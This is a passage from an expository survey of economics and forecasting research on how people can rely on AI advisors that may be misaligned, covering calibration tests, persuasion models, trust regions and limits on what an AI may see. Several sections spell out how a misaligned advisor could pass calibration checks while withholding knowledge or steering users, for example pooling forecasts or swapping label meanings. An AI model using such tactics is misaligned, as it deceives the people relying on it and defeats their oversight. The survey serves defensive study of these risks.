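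The argument depends on how little the principal knows. Once she has seen enough outcomes to tell that only 40% of the patients at 0.6 need treatment, the reversed pattern is no longer admissible and she should stop treating them. She can learn this easily when each forecast is a single probability and she sees many cases. When each forecast is a long list of probabilities, the same forecast may never appear twice, and she may be able to measure only the averages over her regions.

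### When the guarantee is weaker still

Sometimes the principal cannot get even decision calibration. Kiyani and colleagues describe weaker guarantees by a set of test functions $h_1, \dots, h_k$ of the forecast, where the errors must satisfy $\mathbb{E}[h_i(f(X))\,(Y - f(X))] = 0$ for each one. The minimax rule is then to best-respond to an altered forecast, namely the admissible true rates that are worst for her. For a forecast $v$, the altered forecast is

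$$q^\star(v) \in \arg\min_{p}\Bigl\{ \max_{a} u(a,p) + p \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i(v)\,\lambda_i \Bigr\}.$$

The first term is the most she could earn if the true rates were $p$, so minimising it makes her position as bad as possible. The numbers $\lambda_i$ are penalty weights that keep the altered forecasts consistent with the guarantee. She can compute these weights from past data.

If she knows only that the forecasts are unbiased within certain bins, then under the formula she replaces each forecast with the average for its bin. With a single bin, she ignores the individual forecasts. Suppose half the patients have a forecast of 0.3 and half have 0.9, and she knows only that the overall average of 0.6 is right. The minimax rule is to treat everyone, which earns her 0.2 per patient for certain. If she treated only the patients at 0.9, she would earn 0.4 per patient if the forecasts were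 true, but she would lose 0.3 if the true rate were 100% in the group at 0.3 and 20% in the group at 0.9.

Kiyani and colleagues also use a guarantee that ordinary training tends to provide. When a neural network with a linear last layer has finished training to minimise squared error, its errors are uncorrelated with its forecasts. They tested how useful this guarantee is on two datasets. In the first, a principal uses forecasts of daily riders to choose a staffing level for a bicycle-hire scheme. In the second, she uses forecasts of California house values to choose how much to invest in housing. In both, she has three actions, and the outcomes are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

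They compared the plain best response with the minimax rule on ordinary test data. They then changed the outcomes in ways that respected the guarantee but were as harmful as possible to one rule or the other. The average payoffs were:

| Test | Bicycles: best response | Bicycles: minimax rule | Housing: best response | Housing: minimax rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
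| Worst case for the minimax rule | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Worst case for the best response | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

On ordinary data, the minimax rule earned about 2% less than the best response for bicycles and 4% less for housing. In the best response's worst case, it earned about 5% and 7% more. These effects are modest, and the minimax rule still earned much less in the worst cases than on ordinary data. The forecasts also came from networks that the researchers had trained themselves. Honest training would make an advisor's errors uncorrelated with its forecasts, but a principal who receives forecasts from a misaligned advisor cannot assume this and would have to check.

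### U-calibration for unknown principals

Decision calibration requires someone to specify the decision problems in advance. A weather service or a widely used AI model cannot do this for all its users. Kleinberg and colleagues proposed U-calibration for forecasts of a yes-or-no event whose users are unknown. The U-calibration error is the largest external regret that any principal would have if she best-responded to the forecasts:

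$$\mathrm{UCal} = \max_{u}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[\, u(\mathrm{BR}(\beta), y_t) - u(\mathrm{BR}(p_t), y_t) \,\bigr].$$

Here $\beta$ is the overall frequency of the event, and the maximum covers all utility functions with values between −1 and 1. The best response to $\beta$ is the best single action in hindsight. If the error is small, every principal does about as well by following the forecasts as she would by knowing only the overall frequency.

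As the alternating patients showed, a good Brier score does not guarantee this. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, an event happens on 50 of 100 days. The forecaster always announces either 0 or 1, and he is right on 80% of the days when the event happens and 80% of the days when it does not. His Brier score is 0.2, better than the 0.25 he would get by always saying 50%. Each day, a principal bets on whether the event will happen. A bet on the event wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet against it wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. She earns 30 in total by following the forecasts, but would have earned 40 by betting on the event every day. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no single scoring rule solves this problem, because under each one some principal can still do worse by following the forecasts.

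Calibration solves this problem because it guarantees the payoff floor described earlier, but a weaker guarantee is enough. The forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 with true rates of 40% and 100% are badly miscalibrated, yet no principal who follows them has any external regret. Checking principals who choose between two actions at a threshold is enough to verify this, because every other utility function for a yes-or-no outcome can be built from such problems. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the regret at the worst threshold is at least half the U-calibration error. The forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9 fail this test at a threshold of 0.75, where the principal lost 20 and would have earned 0 by treating no one.

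However, U-calibration does not control swap regret. Suppose a principal can give each patient a mild dose, a strong dose or no treatment, which earns 0. The mild dose earns 0.5 if the patient needs treatment and loses 0.5 otherwise, while the strong dose earns 0.8 or loses 1.2. Her best response is the mild dose at a forecast of 0.6 and the strong dose at 0.8. Suppose each forecast is given for 100 patients, and the true rates are 40% and 100%. She loses 10 on the first group and earns 80 on the second, for a total of 70. She has no external regret, because giving all 200 patients the same dose would earn only 40 and treating none would earn 0. But she does have swap regret, because she would have earned 10 more by not treating the patients who got the mild dose.

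*Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes low swap regret for every principal as the stronger goal, which Roth and Shi, among others, have pursued. A misaligned advisor that chooses when to steer a principal towards a particular action could exploit the difference between the weaker goal and this one, as the commuter's advisor could.

With more than two possible outcomes, forecasts can be well calibrated for each outcome separately and still have a large U-calibration error, so checking thresholds one outcome at a time no longer protects every principal.

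### Omniprediction

The overall frequency is a low standard for a principal who knows something about each case. In the earlier example of women and men who all received a forecast of 0.5, the U-calibration error is zero, but she would do much better by treating only the women. Parikshit Gopalan and colleagues introduced a more demanding standard in *Omnipredictors* (2021). It starts from a family of utility functions and a benchmark class $\mathcal{H}$ of rules that choose an action from the recorded features of a case. A forecaster $f$ is an omnipredictor if, for every utility function $u$ in the family,

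$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[u(\mathrm{BR}(f(X)), Y)\bigr] \;\ge\; \max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(h(X), Y)\bigr] - \varepsilon .$$

The paper uses losses instead of utilities, but the meaning is the same. Each principal does nearly as well by best-responding as she would by following the best benchmark rule for her. This guarantee limits external regret against a class of rules, rather than only against fixed actions as U-calibration does.

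Under the original theorem, suitably multicalibrated forecasts are omnipredictors for all convex losses that do not change too abruptly. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later version that needs only calibration and multiaccuracy, and also covers nonconvex losses. Forecasts are multiaccurate if they are right on average within each of many groups, even if they are not right at each forecast value within a group.

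A simulated world in which each outcome occurs with exactly its forecast probability shows why these two conditions are enough. In that world, the best response does at least as well as any benchmark rule. Calibration ensures that the best response does equally well in the real world and the simulated one. Multiaccuracy ensures the same for a benchmark rule, provided the groups include, for each action, the set of cases in which the rule would choose it. The best response therefore does at least as well as the benchmark rule in the real world too. The forecast of 0.5 for everyone fails the second condition for the rule "treat only women", because the average outcome among women is 0.8.

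For a principal who has only the advisor's numbers and a record of outcomes, *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) proves a version of this guarantee for an old statistical method called pool adjacent violators. It sorts cases by forecast and replaces each forecast with the average outcome at that value. Wherever a higher forecast has a lower average outcome, it merges the neighbouring groups. The principal does nearly as well with the corrected forecasts as with any rule that reinterprets the advisor's numbers without reversing their order. The method changes 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.4 and 1.0, so the principal with a threshold of 1/2 earns the full 100. It changes 0.6 and 0.9, with true rates of 80% and 70%, to 0.75 for everyone. The principal with a threshold of 0.75 then earns 0 instead of losing 20, though she would have earned 20 with the simple tally method, which allows the order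 to reverse.

The same reasoning lets a doctor use her own judgement as a benchmark. Suppose she writes down what she would do before she sees each forecast. If the forecasts are decision-calibrated for her, and also unbiased both on the patients she would have treated and on those she would not, then acting on them does at least as well on average as following her own judgement. She might still do better by combining the two, and an advisor that has seen a scan could still leave that information out of its forecasts.

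## How an advisor can be calibrated and still withhold information

Economists who study persuasion have worked out how much an advisor can gain by withholding information while keeping its forecasts calibrated. Their results are a reason not to rely on calibration alone, because an advisor that knows more than the principal can pass every calibration test and still steer her towards the actions it prefers.

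### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the standard model with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge gets 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each wrong one. The prosecutor gets 1 for each conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which tests to order, but he must by law report the full result.

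If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits all 100 defendants, since 70 of them are innocent. If his investigation always finds the truth, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. He gets the most convictions from an investigation that clears 40 of the innocent defendants and points to guilt for the other 30, along with all 30 who are guilty. When the result points to guilt, the defendant is guilty with probability one half. The judge is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and by assumption she convicts, so the prosecutor gets 60 convictions.

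The judge knows why he designed the investigation this way, but she still has no better response. She also gains nothing from the investigation. She is right about 30 of the 60 defendants she convicts and all 40 she acquits, so 70 of her verdicts are correct, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. With a full investigation, all 100 would have been correct.

The prosecutor's only constraint is that the judge's beliefs must average out to the true rate of guilt. Here the judge assigns guilt a probability of 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the other 40%, which averages to the true rate of 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that every pattern of beliefs with the right average can result from some investigation. The persuasion value is the most a persuader can gain from such patterns, which here is 0.6 per defendant.

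The model assumes that the prosecutor openly commits to an investigation and cannot hide or change the result. A calibration test gives an AI advisor with unknown goals the same power to persuade, even though the advisor makes no such commitment.

### What a calibration test lets through

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) studies a repeated game between an advisor that knows the process generating the outcomes and a principal who knows nothing about it. In each period the advisor announces a forecast, and the principal computes the calibration error of the advisor's record so far. If the error is within a tolerance that shrinks to zero over time, the principal takes the best action given the forecast. Otherwise she ignores the forecast, and the advisor incurs a penalty for that period.

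In their example, each day has an 80% chance of repeating the previous day's weather. A truthful advisor forecasts an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. In a sample of ten days, it rained on four of the five days when this advisor forecast 80% and on one of the five when it forecast 20%. A second advisor forecast 60% on five of the same days, three of which were wet, and 40% on the other five, two of which were wet. Both advisors pass the test with no error. A third advisor exaggerated, forecasting 100% when the truthful advisor forecast 80%, and 0% when it forecast 20%. The third advisor fails because one of the days with a 100% forecast was dry and one with a 0% forecast was wet.

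Suppose the principal sells umbrellas from a market stall. If she opens, she earns 3 when it rains and loses 7 when it doesn't. If she stays at home, she earns 0. At a forecast of $p$, opening has expected utility $3p - 7(1-p) = 10p - 7$, so she opens when $p$ is at least 0.7. With the truthful forecasts, she opens on five of the ten days and earns 12 − 7 = 5, or 0.5 a day, which is also her long-run average. With forecasts of 60% and 40%, she never opens and earns nothing, so an advisor working for a rival stallholder would choose those forecasts.

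Her swap regret is zero in both cases. With the truthful forecasts, each action was the best one for the days she took it. With the coarse forecasts, she stayed at home every day, and since it rains half the time, opening every day would have lost her an average of 2 a day.

An advisor that collects a fee whenever she opens would blur its forecasts differently. It would forecast a 70% chance of rain on all the days with a true chance of 80% and on a fifth of the days with a true chance of 20%. In the long run it rains on 70% of the days with this forecast, so the forecasts are calibrated. She opens on 60% of days instead of 50% and only breaks even.

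In both cases the advisor pools days with different true probabilities and gives them all the same forecast, equal to their average. The result is called a mean-preserving contraction of the truthful forecasts. If a share $\lambda_i$ of cases has true probability $p_i$, and the advisor gives the forecast $f_j$ to a share $G_{ij}$ of those cases, then

$$f_j = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i G_{ij}\, p_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i G_{ij}} .$$

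The fee-collecting advisor's forecast of 70% is a weighted average, (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.7. Jain and Perchet prove that calibration allows exactly these contractions, in which forecasts average over the true probabilities, in the long run if the process has stable long-run frequencies. A calibrated advisor can therefore make its forecasts vaguer than its knowledge but not more extreme.

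The most the advisor can get is therefore the persuasion value. If it always passes the test, its forecasts are a contraction of the truth, and a persuader with commitment could choose from the same patterns of belief. The advisor might fail on purpose on some days to make the remaining days more favourable, but a large enough penalty for failing outweighs the gain. To reach the persuasion value, it works out the best way of pooling in advance and draws each day's forecast accordingly. It then does as well as a prosecutor who is legally bound to report honestly, even though it has made no commitment.

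Pooling can involve forecasts that the advisor knows to be badly wrong. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that forecasts whether the market will be in a good state. Each day's state has a 95% chance of repeating the next day, so truthful forecasts are 95% and 5%. The platform wants a reputation for precise forecasts, but its users spend more time on the site when forecasts are vague. For some weights on these two aims, it does best with forecasts of 85% and 15%. On days when it knows the chance is 5%, it forecasts 15% eight times out of nine and 85% the rest of the time. The calibration test does not check which of these days get the 85% forecast, so the platform could choose days when an investor has the most money at stake.

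An advisor can steer the principal because it knows more than the principal does. Foster and Vohra showed that even an advisor that knows nothing about the process can pass the calibration test, but Jain and Perchet find that an advisor gains more from choosing its forecasts strategically when it has information about the process.

Multicalibration removes part of this advantage. If the stallholder checks the forecasts separately after wet days and after dry days, the forecasts of 60% and 40% fail, because it rains on 80% of the days that follow a wet one, whichever forecast the advisor gave. But this works only for information she records herself. If the advisor's advantage comes from a radar image she never sees, she cannot group the days by what the image shows, so she cannot detect the advantage this way.

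### When the test tolerates some error

A test on a finite record has to allow some calibration error, which an advisor can exploit. Suppose the stallholder accepts an error of 0.05 per day. The fee-collecting advisor can now forecast 70% on two fifths of the days when the true chance of rain is 20%, up from one fifth. The stallholder opens on 70% of days, but it rains on only about 63% of those days, and she loses 0.5 a day. In this example, every 0.01 of tolerated error costs her 0.1 a day.

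In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) work out which forecasts serve the advisor best for any such allowance, assuming that the advisor knows the true probabilities and the principal trusts its forecasts. If the advisor's payoff depends only on the principal's action, these forecasts are too high at the top of the range, too low at the bottom and exact in the middle. They note that ordinary neural networks often show a similar pattern, so finding it is not evidence of a motive.

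A larger allowance can even help the principal. In an example from Feng and Tang, a quarter of cases have a probability of about 0.1, half have 0.85, and a quarter have a probability of 1. With no allowance, the advisor forecasts 0.9 for both of the last two groups, and the principal earns 0. As the allowance grows to 0.025, the advisor uses it to forecast a probability near 0 for the first group, and the principal's payoff falls to −0.25.

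Beyond that point, the advisor has enough allowance to overstate the 0.85 cases as 0.9, so it needs fewer certain cases to raise the average. It announces more and more of the certain cases as certain, because the action she then takes is better for both her and the advisor. Her payoff reaches about 2.2 at an allowance of 0.05. With any larger allowance, the advisor also announces certainty for cases that are not certain, and in the example acting on that mistake causes an infinite loss. She could find the best allowance only if she knew the advisor's payoffs, and setting it even slightly too high would be ruinous.

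### When miscalibration has a price

The principal could penalise miscalibration instead of setting a limit. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) analyses a platform that loses reputation in proportion to its calibration error. Its customers cannot see its algorithm, but they understand its incentives and respond to them.

For example, a platform might recommend a product that is worth 1 to a quarter of customers and −1 to the rest. The platform earns 1 per sale and incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ times its calibration error. In its best equilibrium, it recommends the product to half of all customers, including everyone the product suits, and truthfully tells them they have a 50% chance of being satisfied. It could try to sell more by recommending the product to more people while still claiming 50%. Each extra recommendation would add $\lambda/2$ to its penalty, so the platform would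 gain nothing from them if customers buy after only a share $\lambda/2$ of recommendations.

Doubling the penalty from $\lambda = 1$ to $\lambda = 2$ therefore doubles the platform's sales, from 25% of customers to 50%, but the customers who buy still only break even on average. Guo and Shmaya prove that the platform's best equilibrium payoff never falls as the penalty rises, in any problem where the platform wants a sale and the customer chooses whether to buy. A strong penalty makes the platform's claims believable but does not make it disclose more, because a vague but accurate claim incurs no penalty.

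When the penalty is weak, the platform may also make more extreme claims than it would if it could commit itself, because customers can more easily tell when such claims are false. Guo and Shmaya give the example of Airbnb's "superhosts", who are supposed to cancel less than 1% of bookings. A guest who has a booking cancelled and hears of another cancellation has good reason to doubt the label.

Guo and Shmaya also audited a real forecast, the "hot home" label that the property website Redfin gives to houses with at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Of the 2,150 hot homes they followed in Cook County, Illinois, 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time. Outsiders could measure this error without seeing the algorithm. But if Redfin had corrected the label to 53%, the same audit would have revealed nothing about what else Redfin knew about each house.

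### Steering many principals at once

A public forecast may reach thousands of people with different decisions to make. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a government agency that forecasts growing conditions and wants farmers to plant a variety of crops. The agency has to learn the true probabilities from past data.

The algorithm searches for the forecaster that best serves the agency, subject to decision calibration for every farmer. It alternates between picking the forecaster that best balances the agency's goal against penalties for bias and raising the penalties wherever the bias is largest. The agency gets nearly the highest payoff available under the constraint, and every farmer who best-responds has low swap regret. The amount of data the algorithm needs does not grow with the number of conditions it might observe.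 An advisor with imperfect knowledge can therefore steer several people at once while causing them little regret.

Tang and colleagues also show that, with a single principal, requiring full calibration instead of decision calibration would not restrain the advisor. The advisor can take all the forecasts that lead the principal to a given action and replace them with the average outcome over those cases. The new forecasts are fully calibrated, the principal takes the same actions, and the advisor earns just as much.

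### Swap regret as a cap on manipulation

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows a limit to this steering. It considers a repeated game in which one player learns from experience and an opponent knows exactly how she learns. If she has low swap regret, the opponent cannot earn more per round in the long run than the Stackelberg value, which is the most it could earn by announcing its strategy in advance and letting her best-respond.

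Because she has low swap regret, each action she chose is close to a best response to the opponent's average behaviour over the rounds in which she chose it. The opponent could therefore have earned about the same payoff in those rounds by announcing that average in advance, and no announcement earns more than the Stackelberg value. This is true for each of her actions, so the opponent's average payoff over all rounds is at most about the Stackelberg value.

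*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) extends the result to opponents that observe something the player does not, as an advisor does. The cap is then the persuasion value. If the principal's swap regret per round is $\delta$, the advisor can exceed the cap by at most a constant times $\delta$, even if it changes its strategy over time. A principal who best-responds to calibrated forecasts has no swap regret, so she already has this protection.

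Low external regret does not protect a learner from exploitation. Many standard learning algorithms are "mean-based": they nearly always choose an action whose total payoff so far is the highest or close to it. An opponent can exploit such a learner by behaving one way until one action has built up the highest total, then changing. Deng and colleagues construct a game with a Stackelberg value of 0 in which the opponent earns 1 per round by switching halfway through. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) cites a similar result about auctions, in which a seller takes almost all the gains from trade with a mean-based buyer.

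Jain and Perchet show how an advisor can do the same with forecasts, again using weather that has an 80% chance of repeating. The principal has four actions, ranging from one for dry days to one for wet days. She would earn 6.4 a day with truthful forecasts. She keeps a separate record of payoffs for each of the advisor's two labels, "low" and "high".

The advisor uses the labels honestly for the first half of the game, then swaps them. At the swap, it has rained on 20% of the "low" days in her record, and this figure rises only gradually towards 50%. So she keeps choosing actions suited to fairly dry weather on days with an 80% chance of rain. She earns 3.6 a day in the second half and 5 a day over the whole game. The advisor earns 28/11 (about 2.55) a day, compared with a persuasion value of 2.

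Her best single action would also have earned her 5 a day, so she has no external regret, even within each label. But her swap regret is about 1.2 a day.

If she recalibrates an advisor with the simple tally method and best-responds to the past averages, she is a mean-based learner, so the advisor can exploit her by changing what its labels mean. Foster and Hart's randomised procedure avoids this problem because it keeps her final forecasts calibrated.

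A principal with only two actions is safer because low external regret then implies low swap regret, as Deng and colleagues show. Her gain from swapping the two actions equals her gain from always taking the first plus her gain from always taking the second. With three or more actions, she needs low swap regret itself. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learner without low swap regret, there is some game in which an opponent can earn substantially more than the Stackelberg value.

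Lin and Chen point out that the cap can fail when the learner has private information, as a bidder does in an auction, even if her swap regret is low. A doctor who has examined the patient has private information too, so the theorem does not cover her unless the advisor also has access to what she knows.

### The value of withheld knowledge

The cap limits what the advisor gains, but the principal may still get no benefit from the advisor's knowledge. The judge gets 70 verdicts right out of a possible 100, and the stallholder earns 0 when she could have earned 0.5 a day. The payoff floor guarantees only that neither does worse than she would have with no advisor.

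The stallholder also can't tell from the record that she is missing anything. An honest advisor whose instrument could only distinguish days with a 60% chance of rain from days with a 40% chance would give her equally well-calibrated forecasts and the same payoff. The coarse forecasts have a Brier score of 0.24 and the truthful ones have a score of 0.16, but she can't know that 0.16 was possible unless someone else shows her better forecasts, as a second advisor with different interests might.

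## Limiting how far advice can change the decision

A principal can test an advisor's calibration only after she has seen outcomes. A hospital that has just installed an AI system has none yet, and a government that must decide once whether to evacuate a city may never have a record to consult. In some economists' models of this situation, the principal has an estimate of how likely the advisor is to be honest, and she limits how far its advice can change her decision in case it is not.

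### Trust regions

Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, consider an advisor that has evidence about the outcome and reports a probability for each possibility. With a known probability $\pi$, it is aligned and reports truthfully. Otherwise it can report anything, and the principal assumes that it will send whatever report is worst for her. She may also have private information, such as a doctor's impression of the patient. She chooses the rule $\sigma$ for responding to reports that maximises

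$$V(\sigma) = \pi\, \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{honest reports}] + (1-\pi) \min_{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{reports chosen by } \beta],$$

where $\beta$ is any strategy that a misaligned advisor might follow.

Every optimal rule is equivalent to setting a trust region, a set of reports that the principal takes at face value. If a report falls inside the region, she combines it with her own information as if it were true. If it falls outside, she replaces it with a belief on the edge of the region and acts on that.

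To see why, we can think of the rule as a menu of plans, from which each report selects one. Each plan specifies what she will do for each piece of private information she might have.

1. A misaligned advisor can send any report, so it can select any plan on the menu. The harm it can do depends only on which plans are there, and not on which report selects which plan.
2. The principal can therefore match reports to plans as if the advisor were honest. For each report, she uses the plan on the menu with the highest expected utility if the report is true.
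3. For some reports, the menu includes the plan she would choose if she fully believed the report. These reports make up the trust region.
4. For any other report, she uses the plan that loses least if the report is true. This amounts to acting on the nearest belief in the region, where the distance between two beliefs is the utility she loses by acting on one when the other is correct.

She still has to decide how large the menu should be. Adding a plan can only help her if the advisor is honest and can only hurt her if it is misaligned, so the best menu grows as $\pi$ rises in the cases that Dworczak and Smolin solve completely.

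### A doctor and an X-ray system

In one of those cases, a doctor must decide whether a patient needs further tests. Half of all patients are sick. She scores 1 for testing a sick patient or not testing a healthy one, and 0 otherwise. Her interview with the patient gives one probability of sickness, and an AI system's reading of an X-ray gives another. Each probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the two are independent given the patient's true condition.

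If $\pi$ is one half or less, she should ignore the AI. Above one half, the trust region runs from $\underline{m}$ to $1 - \underline{m}$, where

$$\underline{m} = \frac{\sqrt{(1-\pi)(1+2\pi)} - (1-\pi)}{2\pi}.$$

The region is roughly 0.36 to 0.64 for $\pi = 0.75$ and 0.24 to 0.76 for $\pi = 0.9$. Even for $\pi = 0.99$, it extends only from 0.08 to 0.92.

Suppose $\pi = 0.75$, the AI reports a 95% chance of sickness, and the interview alone gives a 20% chance. If the doctor believed the report, Bayes' rule would give a combined probability of 83% and she would order tests. Under the optimal rule she treats the 95% as 64%, so the combined probability is 31% and she doesn't order tests. If the interview had given 40%, the combined probability would have been 54% and she would have ordered them. An almost certain report still counts as evidence, but she needs some support for it from other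 evidence before she orders tests.

The figure of 64% is the average true probability behind a high report once the doctor allows for lies. Imagine 1,000 cases, with an honest advisor in 750 of them. About 270 of the honest reports are above 0.64, and they average 0.82. In the other 250 cases, a misaligned advisor does the most harm by reporting a high probability whenever the true one is below one half. That adds 125 high reports for patients whose true probability averages 0.25. Across all 395 high reports, the average true probability is 0.64. The misaligned advisor can also distribute its false reports so that the average is 0.64 at each high value reported, and then the doctor could not improve on her rule even if she knew the advisor's strategy.

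For $\pi = 0.9$, the model gives the following shares of correct decisions:

| Doctor's rule | Honest advisor | Misaligned advisor | Average at π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the AI | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Believe every report | 83.3% | 25.0% | 77.5% |
| Limit reports to 0.24–0.76 | 82.4% | 55.1% | 79.7% |

The limit lowers her share of correct decisions by less than one percentage point if the advisor is honest, and more than doubles it if the advisor is misaligned. For $\pi = 0.75$, she would decide correctly 68.8% of the time if she believed every report, 75% if she ignored the AI, and 76.7% if she used the right limits.

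This protection is weaker than the payoff floor that calibration provides. If the advisor is misaligned, the doctor who limits reports makes far more mistakes than she would alone. She accepts that risk because she thinks the advisor is unlikely to be misaligned.

The region also depends on the stakes. If missing a sick patient is worse than ordering an unnecessary test, the whole region moves upwards, and the doctor trusts high reports more and low reports less. Dworczak and Smolin suggest that organisations write down such limits in advance and send reports outside them for a second reading or further tests.

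### How likely honesty has to be

With only two possible outcomes, advice is useless in the worst case unless $\pi$ is above one half. Suppose the advisor knows the outcome and is as likely to be misaligned as honest. If a misaligned advisor always names the wrong outcome, the advice is right half the time, so the principal learns nothing from it.

A misaligned advisor has a harder time cancelling out truthful advice when there are more possible outcomes. Suppose a machine has one of four equally likely faults, and an engineer has time to repair one. On her own, she would be right 25% of the time. If $\pi = 0.4$ and she repairs whichever fault the advisor names, she is right at least 40% of the time. A misaligned advisor can avoid naming the real fault, but then it has to name one of the other three. Even if it chooses evenly among them, the named fault is twice as likely to be the real one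 as any other. Advice stops being useful only when $\pi$ falls to one quarter.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that with $N$ possible outcomes the threshold lies between $1/N$ and $1/2$. Its exact value depends on what the advisor knows. The low thresholds also require a principal who can respond in many ways, as the engineer can. If she has only two actions and no private information, $\pi$ must be at least one half however many outcomes there are, and she should trust either every report or none.

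For example, suppose 40% of patients need treatment and an honest advisor would know which ones. If the principal follows the advice, she earns 0.4 per patient when the advisor is honest. A misaligned advisor can recommend treatment for exactly the 60% who do not need it, and she then loses 0.6 per patient. Following the advice beats treating nobody only if $0.4\pi > 0.6(1-\pi)$, so the probability $\pi$ that the advisor is honest must exceed 0.6. The doctor with the X-ray system could take a middle course by adjusting how strong her own evidence had to be before she ordered tests, but this principal has no such threshold to adjust.

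### Choosing what the advisor may use

She may still be able to limit the advisor's influence by controlling the information it works with. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a principal who knows how many patients need treatment overall and decides which further attributes an AI may use to sort them. She knows how common each attribute is, but not how it relates to the need for treatment. The AI reports that relationship, and she treats every group in which the reported rate of need is at least one half. She rejects any report that contradicts the averages she already knows.

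In the paper's main example, 40 of every 100 patients need treatment, and the AI may use an attribute that 40 patients have and 60 lack. In the best case, the patients with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment, and the AI reports this. The decision-maker then treats them and earns 0.4 per patient.

In the worst case, the attribute is just as informative, but the AI reports that nobody with it needs treatment and that two thirds of the others do. Two thirds of 60 is 40, so the report is consistent with everything she knows. She treats the 60 patients without the attribute, none of whom need treatment, and loses 0.6 per patient. Without advice, she would treat nobody and earn 0.

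Fudenberg and Liang plot the worst and best cases for every attribute she could allow, and look for choices that no other choice beats on both. If she weights the best case by $\pi$ and the worst by $1 - \pi$, she always does best at one of three points:

| | Share of patients with the attribute | Worst case | Best case | Optimal when π is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 40% | −0.6 | 0.4 | above 2/3 |
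| Hedge | just under 20% | −0.2 | 0.2 | between 1/2 and 2/3 |
| Distrust | no attribute | 0 | 0 | below 1/2 |

The hedge point works because the attribute is rare. If fewer than 20 patients have it, more than 80 lack it, and fewer than half of those can need treatment because only 40 patients need it in total. The AI therefore cannot persuade her to treat the larger group without contradicting the known total. It can only affect whether she treats the smaller group, so she can gain or lose at most 0.2.

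A slightly more common attribute is much more dangerous. If 30 patients have it, the AI can claim that none of them need treatment and that 40 of the other 70 do. She then treats all 70. If all 30 patients with the attribute actually need treatment, only 10 of the 70 she treats need it, and she loses 0.5 per patient, while the most she could gain from this attribute is 0.3.

When the known rate of need is below one third, as in a population where 30% need treatment, the rule is simpler. If the principal is willing to risk treating 10% of patients wrongly, she can reveal one attribute that 10% of them have, or several rarer ones that together cover 10%. At most a third of the remaining 90% can need treatment, so no acceptable report would lead her to treat them. She can only decide how many patients an attribute affects, because she does not know what correct use of it would look like and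 so cannot make sure that the AI uses it correctly.

The best and worst cases in this model depend on luck as well as motives. The gain of 0.4 requires an attribute that happens to separate the patients perfectly. If the attribute is unrelated to the need for treatment, an honest AI will report that and she will earn 0.

### Quotas and limits on information

The revised version of *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) gives the principal more control by letting her fix the number of patients to treat, while the AI chooses which ones. If she sets the quota at 40 in the example above, a misaligned AI can no longer persuade her to treat 60, so the worst case improves from −0.6 to −0.4. This version has no hedge point, because a small quota now serves the same purpose as a rare attribute.

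A quota limits how much she can gain or lose, but it doesn't make a gain more likely. Each additional patient she lets the AI select could raise or lower her payoff by 1, so the arrangement is worthwhile only if $\pi$ is above one half.

To do better, she has to limit what the AI can learn. Suppose 80 of 180 patients need treatment and $\pi$ is only 3/8. She gives the AI information that might identify patients who certainly need treatment, but never a group in which fewer than a third need it. She sets a quota of 30. An honest AI may find 30 patients who all need treatment, for a gain of 30. At worst, a misaligned AI chooses 30 patients of whom only 10 need it, for a loss of 10. The weighted average is $\tfrac{3}{8} \times 30 - \tfrac{5}{8} \times 10 = 5$, so she benefits from the advisor even though she thinks it is probably misaligned.

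The limit is deliberately one-sided. An AI that can identify patients whom treatment would certainly harm can also select them for treatment, so she withholds the information that would identify them and allows evidence that points strongly towards treatment. In groups where most people need treatment, she does the reverse.

The principal can use the same reasoning to decide where to use the AI at all. Fudenberg and Liang compare three age groups in which 4/9, 7/10 and 1/10 of patients need treatment. As the principal becomes more worried about misalignment, she stops using the AI for the 1/10 group first and for the 4/9 group last. She cannot guarantee that more than a tenth of the patients selected from the 1/10 group will need treatment, whatever information she withholds, but she can guarantee nearly half in the 4/9 group.

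This scheme requires her to know something already about how the visible patterns relate to need, because she must guarantee that no pattern marks a group whose rate of need is below one third. She wanted the AI partly because she lacked that knowledge. Fudenberg and Liang treat these bounds as free choices and do not say how she could derive them from real attributes.

### Known averages and observed outcomes

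The false report about the 60 patients passes because the principal can check it only against an overall average, and the report predicts the right total.

Once she sees outcomes, she can compare them with each forecast separately. None of the 60 patients with a forecast of two thirds needed treatment, and all 40 with a forecast of zero did. The calibration error is 40 + 40 = 80, close to the largest possible for 100 patients. She could reject the forecast of two thirds before seeing every outcome, because if it were correct, the chance that none of the first ten patients she treated needed treatment would be about 1 in 59,000.

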